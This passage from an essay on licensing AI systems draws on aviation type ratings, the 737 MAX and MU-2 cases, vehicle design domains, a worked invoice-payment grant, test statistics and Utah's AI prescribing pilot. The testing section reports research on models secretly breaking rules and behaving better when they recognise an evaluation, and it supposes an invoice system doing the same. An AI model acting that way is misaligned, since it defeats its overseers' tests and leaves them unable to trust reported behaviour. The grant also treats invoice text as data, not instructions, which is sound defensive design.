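Only Level E differences can lead to a separate type rating. Aircraft under one type certificate share a rating if their differences go no higher than Level D. If two aircraft from the same manufacturer have different certificates but their differences go no higher than Level D, the FAA can treat their ratings as a common type rating. The two ratings remain formally separate, but a pilot who holds one can earn the other through a shorter course and a check on the differences alone. The Boeing 757 and 767 are the usual example.

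The FAA can also give credit for one purpose and not others. According to the Federal Register (2007), it found that the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handle similarly enough for recent experience in one to count towards recency in another.

The board can decide some cases from documents alone, such as extra passenger seats or a higher maximum weight, which don't usually change how an aircraft handles. For other modest changes, where the manufacturer proposes Level A or B, pilots take a flight check in the base aircraft and then one in the new aircraft.

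For larger changes, pilots qualified on the base aircraft fly a set of normal and emergency manoeuvres in that aircraft, then repeat them in the new one without training on it. If they perform acceptably, the board treats the two as similar enough in handling for Level B, C or D. Otherwise it assigns Level E, and the new aircraft gets its own rating. After passing, the pilots take the manufacturer's proposed course and a check, then fly realistic trips with weather, air traffic and equipment faults. The FAA adds the trips because a check samples a pilot's skills only in a limited, highly structured setting. Repeated failure at this stage can also result in Level E.

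Having pilots fly the new aircraft without training is a good test because it directly measures how much of their old skill carries over. Pilots can make mistakes even when two cockpits look alike, for example through negative transfer. The board and the manufacturer sensibly agree the pass criteria in advance, but the procedure is weak in that they also agree how many pilots to test. The manufacturer has a large financial interest in the result, since airlines prefer an aircraft that their pilots can fly after a short course.

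Regulators need a different approach when they have no comparable aircraft to go by. In May 2026 the Civil Aviation Authority's *Legislation for new types of Vertical Take-Off and Landing (VTOL) aircraft* proposed rules for electric air taxis and similar machines in the UK. The designs vary so much that similarities in handling "are not established", so the authority would set training for each type using data from its manufacturer. Starting with narrow grants and widening them on evidence is a reasonable default for AI systems too, since nobody yet has a settled list of which office tasks are similar for a model.

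### The Boeing 737 MAX

Every version of the Boeing 737 shares one type rating, from the 1967 original to the 737 MAX, the thirteenth model, which the FAA certified in March 2017. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the 737 lists Level D training, the most that a shared rating allows, for pilots moving from the original to the Next Generation, the family before the MAX. It lists Level B for the move from the Next Generation to the MAX. The board never evaluated a move from the original straight to the MAX. When each new version is compared only with a recent one, a type can change a lot without any single step looking large.

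Level B meant that a Next Generation pilot could qualify on the MAX without simulator training. In July and August 2016 the board had pilots compare the two aircraft and try the proposed course, and it found the course suitable.

The course left out the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal surface at the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft behaved near a stall. According to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*, Boeing did not disclose MCAS in its crew manuals.

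On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest public account of how this happened. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and they blamed faulty design, wrong assumptions about pilots and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, but CBS News reported that a Boeing test pilot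 took more than ten in a 2012 simulator session and found the condition "catastrophic". Boeing noted the result in six internal reports but did not tell the FAA or the airlines. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

Level B training had been a design objective for the MAX. Good Morning America reported the committee's preliminary findings that Boeing played down the idea that MCAS was a "new system" to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and a heavier training requirement.

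A separate type rating might not have prevented the crashes, because the aircraft had a dangerous design fault and no instructor can teach a system that the manufacturer has left out of the manuals. The boundary mattered mainly because staying within Level B made the MAX easier to sell, which gave Boeing an incentive to describe each change as small. An AI vendor would have the same incentive if a customer's rules required full retesting for major updates but not for minor ones.

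The tests also missed how the aircraft behaved when a sensor failed, which led to the accidents. Testers can include only the failures they know to look for. The board re-ran its handling comparison on revised software in March 2019, and the results agreed with those of 2016. Even in 2020, the FAA listed MCAS as changing neither the aircraft's flight characteristics nor its procedures, which may be true when MCAS works.

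The FAA was slow to change the training. In April 2019, after both crashes, a draft from the board still asked only for ground training on MCAS, as Claims Journal's *FAA Board Sees No Need for New Boeing 737 Max Simulator Training* (2019) reported. Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020, and the FAA required it that November. Before flying the MAX, every pilot now has to:

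- trigger MCAS near a stall in the simulator and recover;
- deal with a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail surface keeps moving when it shouldn't, and correct it by hand;
- trim the aircraft by hand during an approach, a go-around (an abandoned landing) and a level-off.

The crew must also handle a false sensor reading on take-off that makes the airspeed unreliable. The FAA added simulator exercises for Next Generation pilots too, because the older aircraft has similar warning and trim systems. The agency kept the MAX on the 737 rating. The training table still gives Level B for the move to the MAX, with a note that special training applies.

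### The Mitsubishi MU-2

The MU-2, a small twin-engined turboprop, required no type rating because it is not a jet and weighs less than the 12,500-pound threshold. A pilot with an ordinary multi-engine rating and the right endorsements could command one, as if control techniques from other twins would carry over to it. But most aeroplanes roll using hinged panels called ailerons, while the MU-2 uses spoilers, which reduce the lift on one wing. Flying quotes a letter in which the FAA warned that control techniques common in other turboprop twins "do not necessarily transfer" to the MU-2.

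An FAA board put the MU-2 at Level E in 2006, and the aviation news outlet AIN (2006) noted the board's comment that Level E aircraft normally qualify for a type rating. The FAA instead wrote a special rule, *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008), which required training specific to the MU-2 but no type rating. AIN (2008) reported that the FAA had done this only once before, in its mid-1990s rule for Robinson helicopters. The MU-2 rule is stricter than a type rating in one way, because pilots must repeat the special training every year. A type rating is a one-time, permanent entry on the certificate, although other rules require practice and checks. The FAA (2016) later moved the MU-2 requirement into its permanent operating rules.

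AIN (2016) counted accidents to US-registered MU-2s on either side of the rule.

| | Eight years before | About eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 16 | 3 |
| Non-fatal accidents | 4 | 5 |
| Deaths | 35 | 12 |

The fall in fatal accidents is too large to attribute to chance alone. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 3 would occur about once in 450 times. The number of deaths is a less reliable measure, because one crash in March 2016 caused seven of the twelve.

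It is harder to say how much of the fall the rule caused. The FAA acted after an unusually bad period, and such periods are often followed by better ones whatever anyone does. Its safety evaluation found that accidents had risen in the previous two years, but also that the accident rate had fallen after the FAA's 1984 and 1996 reviews, neither of which made this training compulsory. Aviation Safety's *Saving The MU-2* likewise dates 63 per cent of the type's 188 recorded accidents to between 1975 and 1994.

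Another problem is that AIN started its "after" period in April 2008, but pilots did not have to comply until February 2009. Its figures are also counts, not rates per hour flown. With only about 350 MU-2s left, according to AIN (2010), the counts would change if a few owners sold their planes or flew less. However, Aviation Safety's longer record has its steepest fall after February 2009, when the rule should have started to work. The rule probably saved lives, but the fivefold drop in fatal accidents likely overstates its effect.

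The MU-2 also shows that a regulator can narrow a boundary without creating a new kind of licence. If a company found that its invoice system handled construction invoices badly, the company could require a separate test for those and leave the rest of the grant unchanged.

### Limiting the conditions as well as the task

A type rating mostly leaves the weather and the route to other rules and to the captain's judgement. Engineers who design automated vehicles can't rely on that judgement, so they specify the conditions under which the system is designed to work, called its operational design domain.

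Robotaxis are the most familiar example. Most commercial automated vehicles operate at Level 4 of the standard scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5, according to *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the transport department in Washington, DC. A Level 4 vehicle drives without human input, but only within its domain, which may cover particular areas, kinds of road and weather. A permit might therefore allow a company's cars to carry passengers in one mapped district, on roads up to a certain speed limit, in nothing worse than light rain. The regulator could suspend the permit if the cars performed badly. Level 5 would cover all roads and conditions.

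Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. A car can use its position to check whether it has reached the edge of the district. Detecting when light rain has become heavy is harder, especially if the rain is degrading the sensors needed to detect it.

Conditions can also interact. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. High winds push the drone off its path and make its speed estimates less accurate. These problems matter little over flat, empty ground, but either can cause a collision among trees, buildings and power lines. Tate and colleagues would therefore license the drone first for light winds over flat ground. After more testing, it could get a licence for heavier winds or for obstacles, but not both together. It would get a general licence only after further evidence.

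Suppose the invoice system has five conditions that can each be easy or hard: currency, supplier history, document quality, order type and tax treatment. These make 32 combinations. If the company allows at most one hard condition at a time, testers need to cover only six, the all-easy case and the five with one hard condition. Allowing two at a time adds ten more. A company that tests foreign-currency bills and scanned bills separately, and then permits scanned foreign-currency bills, has left one of those ten untested.

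### What the system does at the edge

A grant also has to specify what the system does when it reaches the grant's boundary. The system can hand the work to a person, stop, or escalate, which here means asking someone for a decision while continuing other work.

Cars have used the first two. At Level 3 of the driving scale, the car may ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, which works only if they are awake and ready. A Level 4 car can't depend on this. Buckley and colleagues explain that outside its domain, it must either reach a "minimal risk condition", such as parking at the roadside, or pass control to a human driver in the car or at a remote station.

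Garmin's Autoland, an emergency landing system for small aircraft, is a narrow grant with a clear trigger. If the pilot is incapacitated, a passenger can press a button, or the system activates itself when the pilot stops responding. It then chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who has recovered can switch it off.

Permission to land a plane in an emergency is easier to justify than most grants. The task has a definite end, and the alternative is probably a crash, so even an imperfect system is worth having. An invoice system would replace a clerk who would pay the bill correctly the next day, so the company should require much better performance before removing her.

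A clear trigger is useful only if it is reliable. MCAS also had a narrow task and a simple trigger, but the trigger depended on one sensor. For an office system, the equivalent mistake would be to let the model decide from an invoice's text whether the invoice is suspicious. Ordinary software can compare the amount and bank account with the company's records, regardless of the invoice's wording.

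Stopping can also be unsafe. A car that stops in a live traffic lane creates a hazard. If the invoice system stops after sending a payment to the bank but before recording it, it may pay the same bill again when it restarts. The grant should define a safe stopping point, which here means recording the current payment and starting no others.

### A grant for paying invoices

The company's grant might look like this. The figures are for a medium-sized firm and would need adjusting for others.

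| Element | Terms |
|---|---|
| Holder and system | The company holds the grant. It covers one named product with one model version and the tools below. |
| Task | Pay invoices for goods or services that the company ordered and received. |
| Inputs | Invoices in the accounts mailbox, purchase orders and delivery records. The system treats the text of an invoice or email as information, never as an instruction. |
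| Tools | Read those records, schedule a bank payment, record it, and add an item to the clerks' queue. The system has no outgoing email or web access and cannot edit supplier details. |
| Value limit | £2,000 per invoice, £4,000 per supplier per week and £20,000 per day in total. |
| Users | Any accounts clerk may pause the system. Only the finance manager may change its limits, and not by email. |
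| Reversibility | The bank holds each payment until 4 p.m. on the next working day, and a clerk can cancel it before then. |
| Exclusions | New suppliers, bank details that changed in the past 30 days, foreign currencies, credit notes, refunds, part deliveries and disputed bills. |
| Exit behaviour | If a bill fails any condition, leave it unpaid, send it to the clerks with the reason, and carry on with the others. If the bank balance and the records disagree, finish recording the current payment, stop, and alert the finance manager, who alone can restart the system. |

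The daily limit caps the company's losses. With only a limit per invoice, a system that wrongly paid 500 bills of £2,000 in a day would lose £1 million. Suppose a fault starts on Monday morning and a clerk finds it on Friday morning. The payments from Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday have gone, but Thursday's are still on hold, so the company loses at most £60,000. If that is more than it can afford, it needs a lower daily limit or more frequent checks. The weekly limit per supplier deals with large bills that someone has split into small ones.

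The exclusions are there for different reasons. Foreign-currency bills may be safe, but nobody has tested the system on them. A change of bank details is a standard method of fraud, so a person should check it however well the system performs. Recording the reason for each exclusion helps, because the company can remove the first kind after testing and should probably keep the second. A list can also name what is allowed instead, as Utah's prescribing pilot does with drugs.

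Many companies would be tempted to write a shorter grant, such as "The system may handle routine supplier payments and should escalate anything unusual." Suppose a thief breaks into a long-standing supplier's email account and sends a message saying that the firm has changed banks, followed by an invoice for £9,000 that matches a real order. The supplier is familiar, the goods did arrive, and firms often change banks. Under the shorter grant, the system could reasonably treat updating the bank details as part of handling payments, and the payment itself as routine. The thief would get the £9,000, and it isn't clear that the system would have broken any rule.

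The detailed grant stops this at several points, so no single condition has to be perfect. The system cannot edit the bank details. If a careless clerk updates them, the 30-day exclusion applies, and £9,000 is over the limit anyway. If the thief instead sends five bills of £1,800 and the 30-day check fails, the weekly limit lets only two through, and the company has until the next afternoon to cancel them.

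The short version also causes trouble when nobody is attacking the company. Testers can't write a test for "unusual", and two clerks will disagree about whether a late-payment charge is "routine". After an error, nobody could tell whether the system had failed or had done something the grant should not have permitted, so nobody would know whether the vendor needs to fix the product or the company needs to redraw the grant.

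The detailed version costs more to run. If a third of the company's bills involve part deliveries, clerks will still handle those bills. But the system records a reason each time it passes a bill to a clerk, so the company can see which exclusion costs the most and decide whether to run the tests needed to remove it.

The FAA's method can help the company decide whether credit notes belong in the same grant as invoices. Testers could give the unchanged system a few hundred old credit notes whose correct treatment the company already knows. If the system handles them as well as invoices, the company could extend the grant after a short check. If it handles them well only with new instructions, the company should also retest it on invoices, since the new instructions might have made it worse at them. If it still does badly, credit notes need their own grant or should stay with the clerks. The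 737 MAX is a reason to include faulty documents in the sample, such as a credit note with the sign reversed or one that refers to an invoice that doesn't exist. The company should also compare each extension with both the task it originally tested and the latest version of the grant.

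## Testing before the grant

The company now has a written grant for its invoice system, and it needs evidence that the system can do the work within the grant's limits. A pilot supplies the equivalent evidence on the checkride, which usually takes a few hours. Giving an AI system a similar test would be inexpensive, but the company would learn much less from it than the FAA learns from a checkride.

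### What happens on a checkride

Before a candidate can take the test, the eCFR's *§ 61.157 Flight proficiency* requires an instructor to train her on the areas it covers and certify in her logbook that she has finished the training. If she works for an airline, she can instead show that she completed its approved course.

The FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating for Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2019) lists the tasks. The figures below come from that edition. Its replacement, the FAA's *Airline Transport Pilot and Type Rating Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024), has the same list. For the captain moving from an A320 to a 737, it comes to 33 tasks in eight areas, from explaining the aircraft's systems to parking it. (Examiners in an airline's approved programme may work from the programme's own checks.)

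The test starts on the ground, where the examiner asks the applicant about the aircraft's systems and performance limits and how she would handle particular problems. The examiner can sample the material, but must ask about at least one item of knowledge and one of risk management for each task, plus anything the applicant got wrong in a written exam, if the rating required one. The applicant has to pass this part before she flies.

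In the air, or in a simulator, she generally has to perform every skill on the list within set tolerances.

| Situation | Tolerance |
|---|---|
| Following a departure route on instruments | Altitude within 100 feet, heading within 10 degrees, speed within 10 knots |
| Climbing after an engine failure on take-off | Heading within 5 degrees, speed within 5 knots |
| Final stage of an approach without precise vertical guidance | Up to 50 feet above the minimum altitude, never below it |
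| Landing with one engine out | Touchdown between 250 feet before the aiming point and 500 feet beyond it |

The third tolerance is one-sided because flying slightly high does little harm, while flying slightly low can mean hitting something. A test for the invoice system should likewise be stricter about paying a bill twice, which is a serious error, than about paying it a day late.

The examiner writes a scenario beforehand and introduces failures during the flight, which account for much of the difficulty. In a twin-engine airliner, the candidate must handle an engine failure during take-off, fly an approach by hand with an engine out, and land with the flaps stuck or only partly extended. The examiner can add smoke, icing or a loss of cabin pressure. The candidate knows which kinds of failure to expect, but not when they will happen.

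Under the eCFR's *§ 61.43 Practical tests*, a candidate who fails one area fails the whole test, though she keeps credit for the areas she passed if she completes the rest within 60 days. She fails if the examiner has to step in to keep the flight safe, if she repeatedly strays outside the tolerances, or if she is slow to correct a deviation. One brief lapse that she corrects need not count against her. The examiner may ask her to repeat a task when the result is unclear, but may not let her practise it.

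The examiner never averages the results, so three perfect landings can't make up for a mishandled engine failure. People who test AI systems often average their results. An invoice system that scores 98% overall may be getting every part delivery wrong, if part deliveries make up 2% of the sample.

### Why a few hours are enough for a pilot

As a statistical sample, the checkride is tiny. If its 33 tasks were drawn at random from everything a captain might have to do, and she passed all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that she fails fewer than about one task in eleven. No airline would accept that as its only assurance about a captain, so most of the assurance has to come from somewhere else.

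Some of the evidence that a pilot is ready comes from her training history. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, explain that licensing bodies typically require education and supervised experience as well as an exam, and that the exam is meant to show minimum competence. The instructor who signed the pilot's logbook has watched her for many hours, including on days when she flew badly. In the checkride, an examiner who didn't train her checks the instructor's judgement.

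Examiners also rely on what they know about people. Human skills cluster, so an examiner learns about easy tasks by testing hard ones. A pilot who can hold her heading with one engine dead can almost certainly hold it with both running. People also tend to fail in familiar ways, such as shutting down the wrong engine, skipping a checklist, or fixating on one problem, and the FAA's list of risks for each task is in effect a catalogue of these failures.

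Even so, the checkride only sets a minimum standard. The captain in the Perm crash had a recent "Excellent", and the 777 trainee at San Francisco was already carrying passengers. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, wants a national driving test for self-driving cars. It would check things such as turning left without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign and yielding to a small pedestrian (Krisher, 2024, *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans*). Liu also concedes that no test could prevent every crash. His test would still be worthwhile because it would keep the worst cars off the road.

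### Why the same sample says less about an AI system

An AI system can make errors where an examiner wouldn't think to look. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave three chatbot models ten descriptions of patients and asked what might be wrong and how urgently each patient needed care. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of its answers, the best of the three, but chose the right level of care in only 48.8%, the worst. A doctor who diagnoses well can more or less be trusted to judge urgency well too, but an examiner who tested only Llama 3's diagnoses and assumed the same of it would have been badly misled.

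Small changes in wording can also change a chatbot's advice. In the same study, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who had tried only the first message would have recorded a pass. This was an extreme case from an older generation of models, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

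Test items may also have been in the model's training data. If a question has a fixed answer, a model that has memorised it can pass without the skill. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics competitions soon after the problems came out, and found strong signs that the problems of a popular 2024 exam had been in models' training data. Bean and colleagues wrote new patient descriptions to avoid this problem. The FAA publishes its whole list of tasks for pilots, but they still need the skill to pass, because a pilot who knows that an engine will fail still has to land the aeroplane. The company's old invoices were probably never on the public internet, so it is better placed than most. It should still keep its test cases from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them, even by accident.

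A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in OpenAI models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being evaluated, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. A low rate of covert actions in testing may therefore understate the rate in use.

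Pilots always know when they are on a checkride, but this does limited harm because the test mostly measures competence, such as landing with an engine out, which can't be faked. A candidate can fake a careful disposition, however, by reading every checklist aloud during the test and never doing it again. Similarly, the invoice system can't fake the ability to match a bill to an order, but it could follow its payment limits more strictly when the supplier is called "Test Company Ltd" and every amount is a round number. Testers can make this less likely by using real, cluttered documents and by slipping test bills into the live mailbox, where the bank's one-day hold lets a clerk cancel any payment that results.

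### How many trials are enough

If examiners can't rely on errors clustering, they have to fall back on counting. Suppose the system mishandles a fraction *p* of all invoices. The chance that it gets *n* independent invoices right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%, because any higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

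*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

Running 59 trials without a failure shows a failure rate below 5%, 299 show a rate below 1%, and 2,995 show a rate below 0.1%. If the company handles 500 invoices a week, a 1% failure rate would mean five mistakes a week, so for the most damaging errors it may need to show a rate below 0.1%.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. Good systems will therefore often fail the test. A system that fails 0.5% of the time, half the 1% the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error. The company can allow for this by deciding in advance to accept a few failures in a larger sample.

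| Failures found | Trials needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The body granting autonomy has to set the number of trials before testing begins. If it plans 299 trials and adds more after a failure, the test no longer gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Retakes also make it easier for a system that should fail to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, but if the vendor may submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

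The company also has to define failure carefully. A system that sent every bill to the clerks would never make a wrong payment, so the test needs a second measure, such as the share of eligible bills the system pays without help.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 test invoices come from 20 suppliers, each with its own template, and each template either always confuses the system or never does, the company has effectively run 20 trials, and the upper bound is about 14%, not 1%. Bean and colleagues also ran their study with another model playing the patient, and repeated each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten choices of care were either all right or all wrong, so nine of the ten repeats added almost no information. By running the same invoice through the system many times, the company would learn whether the system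 is consistent, but very little about how it handles other invoices.

Every copy of a model has the same blind spots, so a fault that the test misses will appear everywhere at once, whereas an airline's captains have different weaknesses and each captain's affect only that captain's flights. But one good test can serve every customer, so a large sample requires less testing per user.

The figures also hold only for the mix of cases in the test. Suppose the system fails on 0.1% of routine invoices and 10% of awkward ones, and awkward ones are 5% of the total. Its overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If the company takes on a construction business and the awkward share rises to 20%, the rate rises to about 2.1%, even though the system has not changed. A random sample of 299 would also have included only about 15 awkward invoices, enough to show at best that the failure rate on those is below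 about 18%. The company should test a separate, large sample of awkward invoices.

The assumption fails completely for fraud, because a thief looks for the one case that works. In *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, Tate (2019) argues for licensing on accumulated evidence, partly because testers can't try every possible attack or every situation in which an autonomous system must make a decision. For the invoice system, the fixed limits on payments and bank details protect against thieves better than any number of clean trials.

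### The yearly test load

Counting trials takes a lot of staff time when the company has many grants. Suppose it has 50 tasks, the vendor updates the model six times a year, and the company wants 299 clean trials per task after each update. Reviewers would have to check 50 × 6 × 299 = 89,700 trials a year. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 7,500 hours, the work of more than four full-time staff. A 0.1% standard would need ten times as many trials.

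The most obvious way to reduce testing is to set different standards for different tasks. If ten of the 50 can do lasting damage and get 299 trials each, and the other 40 are easy to undo and get 59, the total falls to 32,100 trials a year. If the company also persuades its vendor to send two updates a year instead of six, the total falls to 10,700. Improvements and fixes will then arrive later, though a bad fault would justify an extra update.

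Software can do some of the marking. Bean and colleagues used a program to match the conditions participants typed against a list from doctors, and calibrated it against 200 answers they had scored by hand. It got four wrong. That is accurate enough for comparing groups whose scores are tens of points apart, but a marker that is wrong 2% of the time can't establish that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time. Invoices are easier to mark than free text, since a program can compare the payee, amount and date exactly with what a clerk paid at the time. People then need to look only at the mismatches, some of which will be the clerk's mistakes.

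After an update, the company can run the old and new versions on the same cases and review only those where the answers differ. If 290 of 299 answers are identical and someone has already checked them, only nine need review. This probably saves more work than any other step, but the test becomes less reliable with reuse, because a vendor that fixes each reported failure will gradually fit the product to those 299 invoices. Replacing some of the cases every round would help.

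Two other ways to reduce testing depend on evidence that the company may not have. It would need to know whether success on one task predicts success on another, and whether a minor update requires repeating all the tests.

### Passing the exam and doing the job

A large, clean, well-marked test can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues' main experiment is a clear recent example. They recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked each to treat up to two of the ten patient descriptions as their own symptoms. Three doctors had written the descriptions and agreed unanimously on the right level of care, from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.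 Each group gave 600 responses.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

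Information got lost in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were not very good at picking the correct ones. Command R+, which did worst at naming conditions on its own, mentioned relevant ones most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

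Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a standard benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly beat the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

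The study is limited by its use of 2024 models and of participants who only imagined their symptoms, without the worry or pain that might make them more or less careful. It also measured a person and a chatbot together, whereas the invoice system would mostly work alone. Newer models would score higher on the exam, but the exam can't show whether their users would do better.

Other work suggests that who uses a model, and how, matters at least as much as the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that flagged possible mistakes as they worked. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others. Trained clinicians supplied the facts and judged the advice, the two steps where failures occurred in the British study.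 OpenAI helped run the Nairobi study, so independent replication would help.

This is a problem for any licence based mainly on an exam. Alon Bergman's proposal for medical AI, which starts with licensing exams, is stronger because it adds a supervised period in a particular clinic. For the invoice system, a supplier who leaves out the order number is like a participant who leaves out a symptom. If someone in the finance department has tidied up the test invoices, the system will look better than it is.

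### When simulation earns credit

Pilots can take an entire checkride in a simulator. The eCFR's *§ 61.64 Use of a flight simulator and flight training device* requires the simulator to represent the aircraft type. For a jet, the same rule, which Angle of Attack's *FAR DECODED* reproduces, normally requires a simulator of Level C or higher, the top two of four grades, for the whole test. To get full credit, the applicant also needs experience in real jets, such as an unrestricted type rating on another jet of the same class.

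A simulated environment for the invoice system would have a copy of the accounts software, a mailbox of invented emails and a dummy bank. The company can reproduce the software almost perfectly by installing the same package and loading last year's records, but the people are much harder to imitate. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing the level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

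Regulators trust flight simulators because engineers can compare them with measurements from the real aircraft. The company can do something similar by running the system on recorded invoices and then on live ones under a clerk's supervision. However realistic the simulated mailbox looks, the simulation's results can count towards the 299 trials for those kinds of invoice only if it produces the same kinds of error as these runs, at similar rates.

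Simulated tests should count more readily when an event is too rare or dangerous to wait for. Examiners simulate engine fires, and the company should simulate fraud attempts rather than expose its real suppliers to thieves. A staged bank outage or a forged change of account details shows how the system responds, though not how often such events happen.

A simulation also lets testers find out why the system acted. Tate wants testers to be able to tell whether a vehicle that hit a tree failed to see it, failed to recognise it, or chose to hit it to avoid something worse. A language model's account of its reasons may not be accurate, but testers can change one fact at a time and watch the result. If they delete the delivery record for an otherwise perfect invoice and the system still pays, it was not checking deliveries. Testers could not have learned this from 299 correct payments for goods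 that had arrived.

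## Removing supervision in stages: Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Even after the invoice system passes its tests, few companies would let it pay bills alone right away. A clerk would probably approve its first payments before they went out, then check payments afterwards, then check only a sample. Airlines similarly pair a newly rated captain with an instructor for her first trips. The fullest current example with AI is in Utah, where a chatbot has handled requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026 under a plan that removes doctors' checks in stages.

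### A waiver instead of a licence

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, in 2024. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, in which the state relaxes or agrees not to enforce a particular rule for that company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession has to sign too. The first period lasts at most 12 months, and the office may grant up to two extensions of a year each. It may also end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

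An agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, so it is very similar to the grant the invoice company wrote. It is less like a type rating, which pilots earn by meeting a published standard that applies to everyone, because each company in Utah negotiates its own terms for a temporary exemption. The state's main aim is to learn whether the rule itself should change. That is a sensible way to start when nobody knows what the standard should be, but it makes one company's success weak evidence that another should get the same permission.

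### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic, a New York start-up, signed the first prescribing agreement in October 2025, for 12 months. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title. Doctronic's AI system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

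Doctronic's AI may renew only the drugs on a list of 192 entries, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers and vitamins. The list excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because of their risk of abuse, and the company also left out all injectable drugs. Co-founder Matt Pavelle called the list "very conservative" in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. But it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners for which a bad decision could lead to a stroke or a serious bleed. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

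A renewal works like this:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system reads the label, matches the name, and searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had.
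4. It either renews the prescription or escalates the request to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The system must escalate if the information conflicts (for example, Surescripts shows a different dose), the case is complex, or something suggests that the drug is causing harm. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

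The system checks the prescription against an outside record but relies on the patient for most other information, and the British participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important details. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) examines whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the state's medical board, lists better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

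### How the checks fall away

The signed agreement has three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. The agreement includes benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum scores for passing them.

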